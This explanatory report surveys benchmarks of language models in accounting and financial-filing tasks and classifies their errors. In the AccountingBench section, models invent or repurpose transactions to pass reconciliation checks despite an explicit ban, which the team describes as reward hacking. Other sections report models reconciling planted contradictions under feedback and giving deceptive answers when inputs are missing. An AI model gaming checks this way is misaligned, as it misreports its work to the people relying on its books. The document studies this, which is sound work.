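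With thirty rows, even an exact match means very little. If the model can include or leave out each row, there are 2³⁰ subsets, or about 1.07 billion. If the thirty amounts add up to 50,000.00, there are only about five million possible totals to the cent, so each has more than 200 subsets on average. The subsets aren't spread evenly across the totals, but a search will find a derivation for almost any number near the middle of the range, including one the model made up.

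Researchers who train models to answer questions about tables have measured this problem. Their data often contain the right answer but not the steps, so they search for programs that produce that answer. In *HiTab* (2021), a random search of 15,000 programs per question found an average of 6.12 that gave the right answer. The average fell to 2.13 when the programs also had to agree with information about the correct cells and calculation. In *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021), 2,533 of the 4,868 questions with at least one operation that gave the right number had more than one.

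A system can choose the right derivation even when others would give the same answer. The same study examined 334 correct answers that could be derived in another way, and found that the system's own operation was wrong in only 28. The risk of choosing a wrong one seems to depend heavily on training. *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (2021) compared three training methods on 50 questions that all of them answered correctly but by different routes. The best method used the right route in 58% of cases, and the worst in 10%.

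*Adversarial TableQA* (2018) argues that test data should record which cells the answer depends on, because a wrong choice of cells can still give the right result. The tester can also try each proposed derivation on other inputs, as *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) did with true-or-false sentences about pictures. A random program has a 1/2 chance of being right about one picture, but only a 1/16 chance of being right about four. An amount to the cent is much harder to match by luck, so a coincidental derivation will rarely give the right amount for even one changed statement.

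### Memorised figures and synthetic companies

A figure may also come from a public filing in the model's training data, such as a company's annual report. If the model gives the right revenue, the tester can't tell whether the figure came from training or from the report in its context. If the tester removes the report and the model still gives the figure, the model seems to have made it up. The figure is still invented in the sense defined earlier, because the records neither contain nor imply it, and an accountant couldn't support it with a document. But it comes from training data rather than a guess, and it can be right.

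*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) tested nine models on questions about Mexican regulation with some or all of the evidence missing, and instructed them always to answer. In 38% of responses, the model attributed an answer to the text that the text didn't contain. Another 29% gave a correct answer from memory, 25% gave a wrong one from memory, and 9% declined to answer. Software assigned these labels and no person had checked them, so the percentages are rough.

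Evidence on how often models remember financial data is mixed. *MacroLens* (2026) gave five models a share's ticker symbol and a date, and asked for the closing price. GPT-5.1 and Llama-4 Scout declined all 200 questions. Gemini-3-Flash gave a price 55.5% of the time but came within 5% of the true price only 8.5% of the time, so most of its answers were guesses.

In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), models answered questions about annual reports using passages retrieved by software. When the retrieval failed, they were still right in 6.6% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. The study treats this dependence on retrieval as evidence that the models hadn't memorised the answers. That is reasonable for most answers, but it doesn't explain the ones they got right without the correct passages. *EDINET-Bench* (2025) asked models to name the company behind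 a table from a Japanese filing, and they succeeded at most 5% of the time. Even so, *EDINET-Bench* concludes that only reports published after a model's training could rule out memorisation completely.

A tester can avoid this problem by generating a fictional business with its own invoices, bank statement and ledger, because the model can't have seen those amounts before. If the model still reports a figure after the tester removes every record that contains or implies it, the model must have made it up. The tester also knows the right answer and can choose amounts so that different mistakes produce different wrong answers.

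However, generated records may be tidier than real ones, with consistent supplier names and no missing pages, and a model can guess round amounts. Published test data can end up in later training. Testers can also change an amount in a real filing and check whether the model reports the original amount, which would show that it is relying on memory.

### Masked numbers in annual reports

Zhang and colleagues built FAITH from 10-K reports that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024. They hid numbers in ten randomly chosen sentences from each management discussion. The model received the tables, the sentence introducing each table, and the sentences around the hidden number. Because the information needed to recover the number was in the context, FAITH tests whether models use records correctly, not whether they invent figures when records are missing.

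Some hidden numbers would be impossible to work out, so the researchers had three leading models classify each one as answerable or unanswerable, and kept only those that all three classified as answerable. They had checked this method on 1,124 numbers that financial experts had already labelled. All three models classified 287 of these as answerable, and the experts had given 276 of those the same label. The final set had 2,406 numbers, or "spans", from 453 companies.

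The test has four levels. A lookup needs one table cell. A comparison, such as revenue growth, uses the same measure in different periods or categories. A two-measure calculation, such as a profit margin, combines different items. The top level needs three or more measures or several steps. The scores below are the percentages of numbers that models restored correctly. They date from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested, so the scores don't measure current models.

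| Model | All (2,406) | Lookup (1,606) | Comparison (635) | Two measures (135) | Several (10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.2 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 80.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 73.9 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5 | 47.8 | 49.9 | 43.7 | 10.0 |
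| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.0 | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the reasoning becomes more complex. The table only partly supports this. The top level has ten numbers, so one answer moves the score by 10 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B did better on two-measure calculations than on lookups. The way the researchers assigned levels may have contributed to this. They asked the models how they had reached each answer and used the most common reply from the models that were right. A number that no model restored would have no level, which probably explains why the four levels add up to only 2,386.

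The decline is clearer in a smaller set of 300 numbers, where experts assigned the levels. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.9% on lookups to 87.9% on comparisons, 72.7% on two-measure calculations and 37.5% on the eight hardest numbers. The published scores for Claude Sonnet 4 also contain a mistake, since its results by level imply about 92% overall instead of 95.6%.

The level narrows down the cause. A failed lookup involves no calculation, so the model must have chosen the wrong cell, copied it incorrectly or invented the value. A failed calculation could involve any of these mistakes or a wrong formula. To narrow it down further, the researchers had to read the models' working, which is how they found the missing "million" and the forgotten debt described in the first section. Their scoring rounds both numbers to the precision of the coarser one, so "$20 million" counts as correct for $20.2 million.

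### Sorting mistakes by similarity

Reading every wrong answer is slow, so it would help if software could sort them. Pelgrom and Grahn (2025), in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, tried this with 3,000 photographs and scans of Swedish receipts. Two models extracted the date, total, VAT, merchant and organisation number from each one. After removing answers that matched, the researchers had 644 mistakes from GPT-4o and 4,858 from ARIA, an open model. They sorted these by hand into three groups:

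| Group | GPT-4o | ARIA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identification: the model didn't find the requested information | 138 | 4,124 |
| Presentation: the model found it but wrote it slightly wrong | 403 | 605 |
| Skewed data: the model gave a value that wasn't a misreading of anything on the receipt | 103 | 129 |

Presentation mistakes are mostly copying errors. The skewed data group is the closest to invented figures. The researchers attribute skewed values to training data, but they inferred this from the answers and didn't test it.

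They then measured how similar each wrong answer was to the right one, using the Ratcliff/Obershelp method. It finds the longest run of characters that two strings share, repeats the search on either side of that run, and divides twice the number of matched characters by the strings' combined length. Every identification mistake scored below 60%, and every presentation mistake scored 60% or more.

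This is less impressive than it sounds, because the groups are partly defined by similarity. ARIA also left the field blank in 3,579 of its mistakes, and a blank shares no characters with any value. More importantly, the threshold doesn't isolate invented values. According to the abstract, only identification mistakes scored below 60%, but the results include 25 skewed values in that range. The other 207 skewed values scored 60% or more, as the copying errors did. Nearly all of GPT-4o's skewed values were organisation numbers, and a made-up number in the right format will often share digits with the real one.

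The receipts required no calculation, so the study couldn't test procedural errors. The bank statement shows what would happen to them. Compared with the correct 4934.90, written without commas, the answers score as follows:

| Answer | Kind of error | Similarity |
|---:|---|---:|
| 5249.90 | Procedural | 71% |
| 5564.90 | Procedural | 57% |
| 4845.00 | Procedural | 57% |
| 5294.90 | Copying | 71% |
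| 5120.00 | Invented | 29% |

The copying error and one procedural error get the same score, while the other two procedural errors and the invented figure fall below the threshold. Similarity may help testers find misspellings in extracted text, but it gives them little information about how a model reached a total. Measuring it also requires the right answer, which is available in a test but not in everyday bookkeeping.

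### How one error gets several labels

Testers who know what happened may still disagree on what to call it. *Fin-RATE* has labels for wrong units, wrong periods and "computation logic", which means using correct values with the wrong formula or arithmetic. But its "numeric hallucination" label can also apply to a value that merely contradicts the evidence, and its broader hallucination category covers anything that directly contradicts the reference answer, as most wrong totals do. Three language models assign the labels, and the benchmark keeps any label that at least one of them gives, so one answer can easily count as both a hallucination and a calculation error.

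In one of the benchmark's published examples, a model recalled two revenue shares, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year. The benchmark describes this as both a temporal error and a hallucinated comparison, although both numbers were real.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk make a narrower distinction. They use "fabricated data" for a share price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the available data, and "table misinterpretation" for a price-to-earnings ratio of 18.34 that came from confusing rows in a table. The two numbers look equally plausible, so a tester can tell them apart only by searching the source. Their list also includes a harder case, in which a model replaced missing earnings with zero and kept calculating. The zero is an invented input, but it came from a faulty rule for handling missing values, so the answer also contains a procedural error.

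Applying the published definitions to the bank statement gives roughly these labels:

| Error | *Fin-RATE* | Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk | Pelgrom and Grahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120.00, invented | Numeric hallucination | Fabricated data | Skewed data |
| 5,294.90, supplier payment misread | Numeric hallucination | No exact match; table misinterpretation is closest | Presentation |
| 5,564.90, refund added | Computation logic, numeric hallucination or both | Aggregation error | None |
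| Last month's total | Time mismatch, perhaps also numeric hallucination | Temporal mismatch is closest | Identification |

A "hallucination rate" based on Fin-RATE's labels could therefore include all four errors, while a count of fabricated data would include only one. To compare results across studies, a reader needs details such as whether each figure had a source, whether the digits matched and which step failed.

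## When the records are available, which errors do tests find?

In accounting work such as reconciling accounts or posting entries, models that have the documents they need mostly make procedural errors. They apply the wrong rule, use the wrong data or drop a correct result. When they only have to extract a figure from a filing, they often give it at the wrong scale or take it from the wrong column. Invented figures seem less common in both settings, but most of these tests don't count them separately, and one study reports a great many.

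### Closing the books in simulated companies

The most detailed evidence on accounting work comes from APEX-Accounting, which the data company Mercor built with Ramp, a finance software company. Its 160 tasks consist of 61 reconciliations, 45 schedules and accruals, 28 comparisons of results with a budget or an earlier period, and 26 data-entry tasks. The model receives a short request that doesn't explain the method and must find and read the relevant files, 7.5 on average, among a fictional company's month-end records.

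Accounting experts solved every task and wrote an average of 13.7 yes-or-no criteria for each. A typical criterion is whether the answer gives a particular total as $23,500.00. A language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, marked each criterion by reading only the final answer. Benchek and colleagues compared its marks with those of three experts on 1,687 criteria and found that it agreed with the experts' majority verdict 97.1% of the time.

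Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best of the nine models, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 met 52.6%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 51.5%, and the weakest model, Qwen3.5-397B, 24.4%. Claude Fable 5 gave a fully correct answer in only 9.5% of single attempts, and on 93 of the 160 tasks, no model ever did.

The repeated attempts also suggest that the failures weren't mostly random slips. If Claude Fable 5 had an independent 9.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would solve about 55% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. It solved 20.1%, so its successes and failures tended to repeat on the same tasks, though it solved only 1.9% of tasks all eight times.

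Newer models score higher, but on a different set of tasks. The current leaderboard, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, has 100 tasks and a top score of 71.5%. The tasks have slightly more criteria, averaging 14.75 each, and the score averages four runs instead of three. The judge also penalises answers that hedge between several values. The rise from 56.4% to 71.5% therefore doesn't measure how much models improved. According to Mercor, the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

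### A reconciliation that balanced at zero

One of the benchmark's public practice tasks shows how an answer can be wrong even when its figures are real. A law firm pays some costs on its clients' behalf and should record them as an asset, in account 1300, until the clients repay them. The model had to reconcile the firm's list of these costs with the ledger and look for any that the firm had recorded in the wrong place.

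Muse Spark 1.1 found a balance of $0.00 in both records. It relabelled three small items worth $2,950.00 and reported that the ledger needed no adjustment. But the firm had recorded $23,500.00 in contract attorney fees as an expense in account 5000, when they belonged in account 1300. The balances agreed because both records left out these fees. The model met 11 of the 24 criteria.

The model had retrieved the attorneys' bills, but it hadn't opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the cost. Benchek and colleagues therefore give incomplete information gathering as the main cause. They also describe a resulting reasoning failure, in which the model treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing.

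### The 74 labelled failures

To study failures more widely, the researchers worked with accounting experts to list 39 failure types in seven groups. They then had a language model label each of 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models.

| Main cause | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.1 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-numeric reasoning | 10 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| Data handling | 4 | 7 | 5 | 16 |
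| Dropping or contradicting a correct result | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Misapplying an if-then rule | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Combining sources incorrectly | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gathering information | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Following instructions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Planning and self-correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 28 | 22 | 74 |

The first five rows are reasoning failures and make up 53 of the 74. "Non-numeric reasoning" covers mistakes about what the evidence means. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. "Data handling" covers cases where the model interpreted the data correctly but filtered, joined or added it wrongly, such as a join that counts a supplier payment twice. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, subtracted out-of-order rooms from a count of room-nights that should have stayed fixed.

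Some models reached a correct result and then changed it to a wrong one. Muse Spark 1.1 allocated costs correctly, then rescaled the weights, which made the allocation wrong. The researchers report that models often had the right documents and even the right intermediate values before they made an error.

The labelling model didn't assign any failures to numerical reasoning, which covers wrong calculations, or to tool use. It also didn't use the labels for misstating a correct result in the final answer, introducing an inconsistency while reconstructing a value, or attributing information to a source that doesn't contain it. If these labels are correct, the best models' failures were almost entirely procedural.

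### How far the labels can be trusted

There is fairly good evidence that reasoning is the main difficulty. The researchers also ran eight of the models in a second software environment, which checked tool requests before carrying them out, blocked repeated calls and let models delegate work. The average score rose by only 1.2 points. If tool problems had caused many of the failures, it should have risen more.

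Professional auditors found related mistakes in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) when they compared agents' working papers with ones that auditors had completed. Some agents added details to a table but didn't account for the fact that those amounts should be left out of the column total. Others looked only at the most obvious document, such as a shipping schedule, and concluded that the information didn't exist, even though it was in the full shipping log. The review was qualitative, so it doesn't show how common each mistake was, but it doesn't depend on a language model's labels.

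The absence of invented figures is much less certain, because none of the 39 failure types describes them. If a model failed to find an invoice and made up its amount, the labelling model could call this an incomplete search, since each failure is counted under only one main cause. Ten of the 74 failures were about gathering information, and the counts don't show what the models did after missing the evidence.

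The choice of runs also affects which errors the analysis finds. Of the three models' 3,840 attempts, about 3,500 fell short of full marks. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes the analysis as covering every failed run, but according to the paper, the researchers sampled 74 with low scores. A model that misunderstands an accounting rule can fail most of a task's criteria, while one that miscopies a single amount may fail only one, so low-scoring runs probably contain relatively few failures caused by small slips.

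The 97.1% agreement with experts does not apply here either, because it measures how well a model marked criteria, which is easier than deciding why an answer went wrong. Even with perfect labels and a random sample, finding no cases in 74 would be consistent with a true share of up to about 4% at the 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is greater, partly because some tasks caused the same failure in two models.

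Benchek and colleagues also removed 24 tasks with incomplete information, in which the model should have declined or asked for clarification, citing practical reasons such as the human support these tasks would need. Missing information gives a model more opportunity to invent something, so the remaining tasks probably understate how often that happens in practice. The researchers then kept only the hardest simulated companies, based on the scores of three earlier models. The failure shares therefore describe difficult tasks with sufficient evidence and may not apply to routine bookkeeping.

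### Correct formulas with wrong values

Tests of spreadsheet work show how one wrong number can spread through correct calculations. In Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), agents receive source files and a description of a business, and must build a working financial model in Excel that would take a human expert at least five hours. In one version of the test, they build the whole workbook from scratch. Excel recalculates it, and a language model then checks the values, formulas and presentation separately.

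| Model | Numerical checks passed | Formula checks passed | Presentation checks passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% | 89% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63% | 88% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 89% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 45% | 41% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score when Vals AI archived this version of the benchmark in October 2026. It scored only one point higher than Claude Fable 5 in each column, and both models passed far more formula checks than numerical ones.

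Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it uses the right cells, even if those cells contain wrong values. Suppose a company had revenue of 1,000 last year, expects it to grow by 5%, and spends 60% of its revenue on costs. The agent enters the previous year's revenue by mistake:

| Item | How the spreadsheet gets it | Correct value | Value after the mistake |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Last year's revenue | Entered by the agent | 1,000 | 900 |
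| This year's revenue | Last year's revenue × 1.05 | 1,050 | 945 |
| Costs | This year's revenue × 0.60 | 630 | 567 |
| Profit | This year's revenue − costs | 420 | 378 |

All four values are wrong even though all three formulas are correct, so a test that checked every item would record four numerical failures for one mistake. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 36% of the numerical checks, but it didn't necessarily make a separate mistake in each. The wrong input can also be the result of another formula, so a procedural error early in the workbook can make later values wrong even if every later formula is correct.

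Scores for different kinds of financial model fit this explanation. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of company data, where a mistake in one place tends not to affect others. It scored 70% on both leveraged buyouts (purchases of a company largely with borrowed money) and discounted cash flow models (which value a company from its expected future cash). Both involve long chains of linked calculations.

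The scores don't show how the wrong inputs arose. In the example, the agent took 900 from the wrong year, which is a procedural error, but the results would look the same if it had misread the figure or made it up.

The breakdown is also a poor way to rank models. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 69% of the numerical checks, more than any other model, but scored only 53.5% for workbooks built from scratch. That is lower than all three of its scores in the breakdown, perhaps because the breakdown leaves out runs that didn't produce a usable workbook.

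### Extracting figures from filings

Reading a single figure from an annual report requires much less accounting judgment, and the mistakes are different. Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos tested a language model with no special training on a random sample of 5,000 reports filed in the United States between 2014 and 2023. They asked it for 26 measures, such as total assets and current income tax expense, and gave it the financial information as plain text, HTML (the format of web pages) or tagged XBRL data.

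Markelevich (2025) summarises the error rates by section of the report, and Lugo (2026), in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, gives the overall rates:

| | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All errors | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Errors on the main financial statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Errors on the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Scale errors | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

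Scale errors almost disappear with XBRL because the tagged amounts are in single dollars, so the model doesn't have to look for the scale elsewhere in the table.

Tags did much less to prevent other mistakes. If the scale errors and the overall error rates are shares of the same queries, subtracting the scale errors leaves error rates of 10.08% for plain text, 9.94% for HTML and 9.08% for XBRL, so nearly all of the overall improvement came from getting the scale right. The model still confused similar items or selected the wrong figure.

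A filing can contain many tagged values for the same item, covering different years, quarters and parts of the business. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026), an audit of a competition on checking filings, identifies choosing between these values, rather than reading them, as the hard part of extraction. An error labelled as a miscalculation may therefore have begun with choosing the wrong figure.

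Lugo reports that hallucinations stayed below 2% when the model had the filing. Even that low rate could account for up to about a fifth of the errors with XBRL, where the total error rate was 9.19%, if both rates cover all queries. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a newer version of Google's Gemini, it made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML. These results may not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

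More recent evidence points the same way for small models. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested ten open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card. The models answered 1,000 questions about recent filings and had to name the page and quote the passage containing each figure. A program checked that the quote was real and included the number. On the 875 questions that could be answered from the pages, the models gave a correct figure with a valid quote between 17.1% and 82.7% of the time.

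On these questions, the ten models also gave 944 wrong answers that passed every automatic check. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from the wrong period or column, and 13% were for the wrong item. For example, Qwen3.5-9B was asked for the change in Bank of America's derivatives over nine months of 2025. It quoted the correct line, which contained four figures, but answered −2,874 instead of the neighbouring 3,145. Five of the models had an option to reason at length before answering, and all five made fewer of these errors with it turned on.

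We can learn little about invention from these percentages, because the checks had already removed answers whose number wasn't in the quote. For another 125 questions, the figure was missing from the pages, yet the ten models together gave 73 answers that passed the checks. Under the definitions given earlier, these answers are procedural errors, although Nandula calls them invented. Each number appeared in a real quote, but the models used it to answer a question about a different figure.

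Models can also fail when software has already selected the right facts. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) reports tests of six model setups on 432 questions. With every necessary XBRL fact in the context, the models averaged 94.2% on a measure that also required suitable citations. The failures included wrong values, calculation mistakes, missing citations and refusals to answer.

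The same study shows why a lower refusal rate isn't always an improvement. With passages from a standard keyword search, models declined 22.5% of the questions. With a method that preserved the structure of tables, they declined only 3.4%, but the additional answers contained more wrong values and calculation errors.

### Choosing accounts and writing entries

DualEntry, which sells accounting software with AI features, tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows. The best, ChatGPT 5.4, scored 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. A DualEntry engineer said a model could score 92% on choosing an account for a bank transaction but only 30–40% on writing a journal entry with several lines and exact debits and credits.

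One of the easier questions asked how to classify a $450 payment to Staples, and the expected answer was something like "Office Supplies". There are more ways to get a complete entry wrong. The engineer also said that models good at arithmetic often scored above 90% on bank reconciliation, while others made up intermediate steps or failed to adjust for deposits that the bank hadn't yet recorded. These mistakes include both invented figures and procedural errors, but DualEntry didn't publish a count of each.

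DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* warns that such mistakes cause further errors in reporting and the month-end close. This is plausible, since later steps use the results of earlier ones, but the gap between 92% and 30–40% concerns classification and journal entries, not a full close. DualEntry has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a specialised alternative to the general models it tested.

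In *Crypto Accounting Bench*, by contrast, the models mainly had difficulty choosing the right account. The twelve models put amounts on the correct debit or credit side 98.1% of the time, but chose the most important account correctly in only 56.3% of cases, even counting the best of three attempts.

The tasks partly explain why this result differs from DualEntry's. Most people could guess the account for a payment to an office supplies shop. But a typical task in *Crypto Accounting Bench* offered 569 accounts, and the right one could depend on which wallet held the asset, which company owned it and how the business had recorded similar transactions before. Two identical receipts could belong in different accounts because they came from different trading strategies.

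An account marked wrong in this test isn't always bad accounting, because the answer key is the entry that the organisation posted, and accountants have treated crypto-assets in different ways. The models also received the amounts as part of the evidence, so their high accuracy on amounts shows that they could use the figures supplied, but not what they would do if a figure were missing.

### Reports of frequent invention

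The main evidence on the other side comes from *Fin-RATE*, which tested 17 models on questions about company filings. On questions about a single document, the best model answered only 57.48% correctly even when given the correct source text, compared with 92.40% for human experts. On questions that compared companies, the judges found 22,885 cases of "entity-attribute hallucination" across the models' 42,500 answers.

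In some of these errors, the model clearly invented figures despite having the right document. One model had to work out a company's current ratio, which is its short-term assets divided by its short-term liabilities. The balance sheet contained both figures, but the model made up values and reported the opposite of the true trend.

The large total is still a poor estimate of how many figures the models invented, because the labels described earlier are broad. The questions also call for written comparisons, so an unsupported statement about a company can count toward the total even if it contains no number.

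The rates also varied by type of model. *Fin-RATE* describes hallucination rates as low for the proprietary models, which included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. These models hallucinated less often when comparing companies than when working from single documents, but they contradicted the evidence more often. Models with extra training on financial text hallucinated the most. The researchers suggest that this training led them to fill gaps with familiar financial patterns. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small, so the results are weak evidence about the systems in *APEX-Accounting*. They are more relevant to a company that runs a small specialised model on its own computers.

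Invented information can also make up a substantial share of a model's errors even when it is rare. In the University of St. Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance but is often blind*, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 91.6% of questions about annual reports correctly and invented information in 3.2% of its answers. If all the invented answers were wrong, they made up about 38% of its mistakes. Across the eleven models tested, the study attributes two-thirds of all errors to problems finding information in the reports. If the search misses an answer, the model can't use it, even though it is in the report.

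## Do models invent entries when a record is missing or the accounts will not balance?

Models sometimes invent entries, and the risk seems higher when a task rewards passing a check. In a 2025 test on a real company's books, models used false or unrelated transactions to pass a reconciliation check. When a figure is missing from a document, many newer models report the gap, but some answer with a real figure that measures something else.

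### A year of real books

In July 2025, the New York research team Penrose published AccountingBench, in which models closed a software company's books month by month, using a year of its financial data. The company had millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's balances after the first month. Later, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

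Members of the benchmark team described the setup in a Hacker News discussion, archived on frontpage. The models could query the company's data, write Python programs and look up their own earlier decisions. The ledger already held eight months of transactions showing how the company categorised its costs. The team cleared the models' context every month, so an overfull context can't explain all of the decline. They also ran each experiment three times and charted only the run with the best final accuracy, so the published chart is flattering.

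Early mistakes carried forward through the ledger. The first month began with clean balances, so models could track down any discrepancy. In a later month, a model might find that the opening bank balance in its ledger differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. Models tended to do nothing about this, or to make one quick pass without removing duplicates, and the wrong balance then caused more errors the following month.

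Yet the models kept passing the reconciliation checks. The checks compared the ledger with the bank statement and required the model to identify transactions that explained the difference, such as payments the bank hadn't yet processed. Penrose's write-up, quoted in the same discussion, describes models "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones" to account for the difference. One agent wrote in its log that it would "just find a historical transaction" of the right size.

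Penrose had explicitly forbidden this. According to the team, the models did it less often at first but eventually ignored the instruction. The write-up names Claude and Grok as the models that kept trying until they got past the checks. One reader noted that a few other models gave up instead, and argued that giving up was better behaviour for bookkeeping. A team member described the errors as "more reward hacking vs pure hallucinations". Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the work it is meant to measure.

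This shows that models made unsupported entries to pass a check, but not how often. Penrose doesn't seem to have published newer runs, so the 15% figure applies to models from mid-2025.

### What a plug entry hides

A plug entry has no supporting evidence and is added only to make accounts balance. Suppose the program that reads the first section's bank statement misses the software row. The remaining rows take the balance from 10,000.00 to 9,355.00, but the statement closes at 9,265.10. A model can remove the 89.90 difference by posting that amount to "other expenses".

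| | Row missing | Row missing, with plug | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bank balance in the ledger | 9,355.00 | 9,265.10 | 9,265.10 |
| Difference from the statement | 89.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Spending net of refunds | 4,845.00 | 4,934.90 | 4,934.90 |
| Software expense | 0.00 | 0.00 | 89.90 |
| Other expenses | 0.00 | 89.90 | 0.00 |

The plug corrects the total for spending, but the software expense is still missing, and the plug has removed the 89.90 difference that would have led a reviewer to look for it.

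The amount isn't an invented figure as defined earlier, because the model calculated it from two real balances. Treating an unexplained difference as an expense is a procedural error, but the expense itself is invented because nothing the model received shows such a purchase. Any supplier or date the model adds would also be invented. If the model instead reposted a real payment of 89.90 from an earlier month, every detail would have a source and the error would be entirely procedural.

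One plug can also cover several mistakes. If the model omits the software row and misreads the supplier payment as 1,620.00, the ledger balance is 8,995.00, which is 270.10 too low. An "other income" line of 270.10 makes the balances agree. That amount matches neither the missing 89.90 nor the 360.00 misreading, so a reviewer who searched the statement for it would find nothing.

### Pressure to make the accounts agree

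Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of pressure under more controlled conditions in *FinBalance*. They generated bundles of invoices, bank statements and other documents for fictional businesses, and planted a contradiction in 230 of the bundles. In one, a customer's tax-exemption certificate had expired, but the invoice still charged no tax. The correct response was to flag and identify the contradiction, and to leave the journal entries and balance sheet empty.

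Six models noticed that something was wrong in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts and identified the right contradiction in 994. When a bank statement's closing balance conflicted with its rows, they identified the problem in 98% of attempts. These models could therefore usually recognise the kind of gap that a lost software row would leave, at least when asked to look for contradictions.

The researchers then gave some models feedback and one chance to revise their answers. A program calculated the balance sheet implied by a model's own journal entries and reported where it differed from the one the model had submitted. For three models, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the share of contradictions they correctly identified fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

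This part of the test had only 23 contradictory bundles, so the falls correspond to about 3, 4 and 12 bundles, and the first wasn't statistically significant. Tumpati and colleagues suggest that the feedback led models to reconcile the documents when they should have questioned them. This is plausible because the message listed differences between balance sheets but not contradictions in the evidence. However, the experiment measured missed contradictions, not how many false entries the models made.

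Nandula's test of small models on company filings found a similar problem with retries. When an answer failed an automatic check, such as the requirement to quote the page exactly, the software identified the failed check and prompted the model to answer again. Retrying raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed every check, and it significantly increased that number for four of the ten models. For Microsoft's Phi-4, 16 of 177 retried answers became wrong answers that passed. A model could pass by keeping the wrong value and quoting a different line that contained it.

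### Removing the input

Other tests remove something the answer depends on and count how often the model answers anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on a version of CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the images removed. The older model o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. When web-browsing tools were faulty, the rates were 61% and 11%.

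OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with missing information or broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The improvement fits the earlier argument that training can reward or discourage guessing, but the two models also differ in other ways. Some gaps are harder to notice than a missing image. On AbstentionBench, which includes vague questions and questions with false premises, gpt-5-thinking recognised only 53% of the cases where it should have declined to answer, compared with 44% for o3.

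More recently, Nandula tested ten models on financial documents with questions about figures missing from the pages. The instructions allowed "not found" as an answer, and the models gave it in 1,168 of 1,250 attempts, or 93%. The weakest model gave it 77.6% of the time. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 gave it every time but was right on only 42.3% of the questions that did have an answer, so declining reliably doesn't make a model good at extraction. Qwen3.5-9B answered "not found" for 124 of the 125 missing figures and was also the most accurate of the ten models on the other questions.

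A missing figure is harder for models to handle when the data contain a similar one. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, asked models about Indian mutual funds. When the data included every relevant figure with a clear label, three models gave 7 wrong answers out of 126. When the data contained only a vaguely named figure that wasn't the one requested, they gave 96 wrong answers.

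In one case, GPT-4.1 was asked for the net inflow into a category of funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The only figure given was 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), in a field called "growth". That figure was the change in the funds' total assets, which also includes market movements. GPT-4.1 reported it as the net inflow, but the true figure was 29,329 crore.

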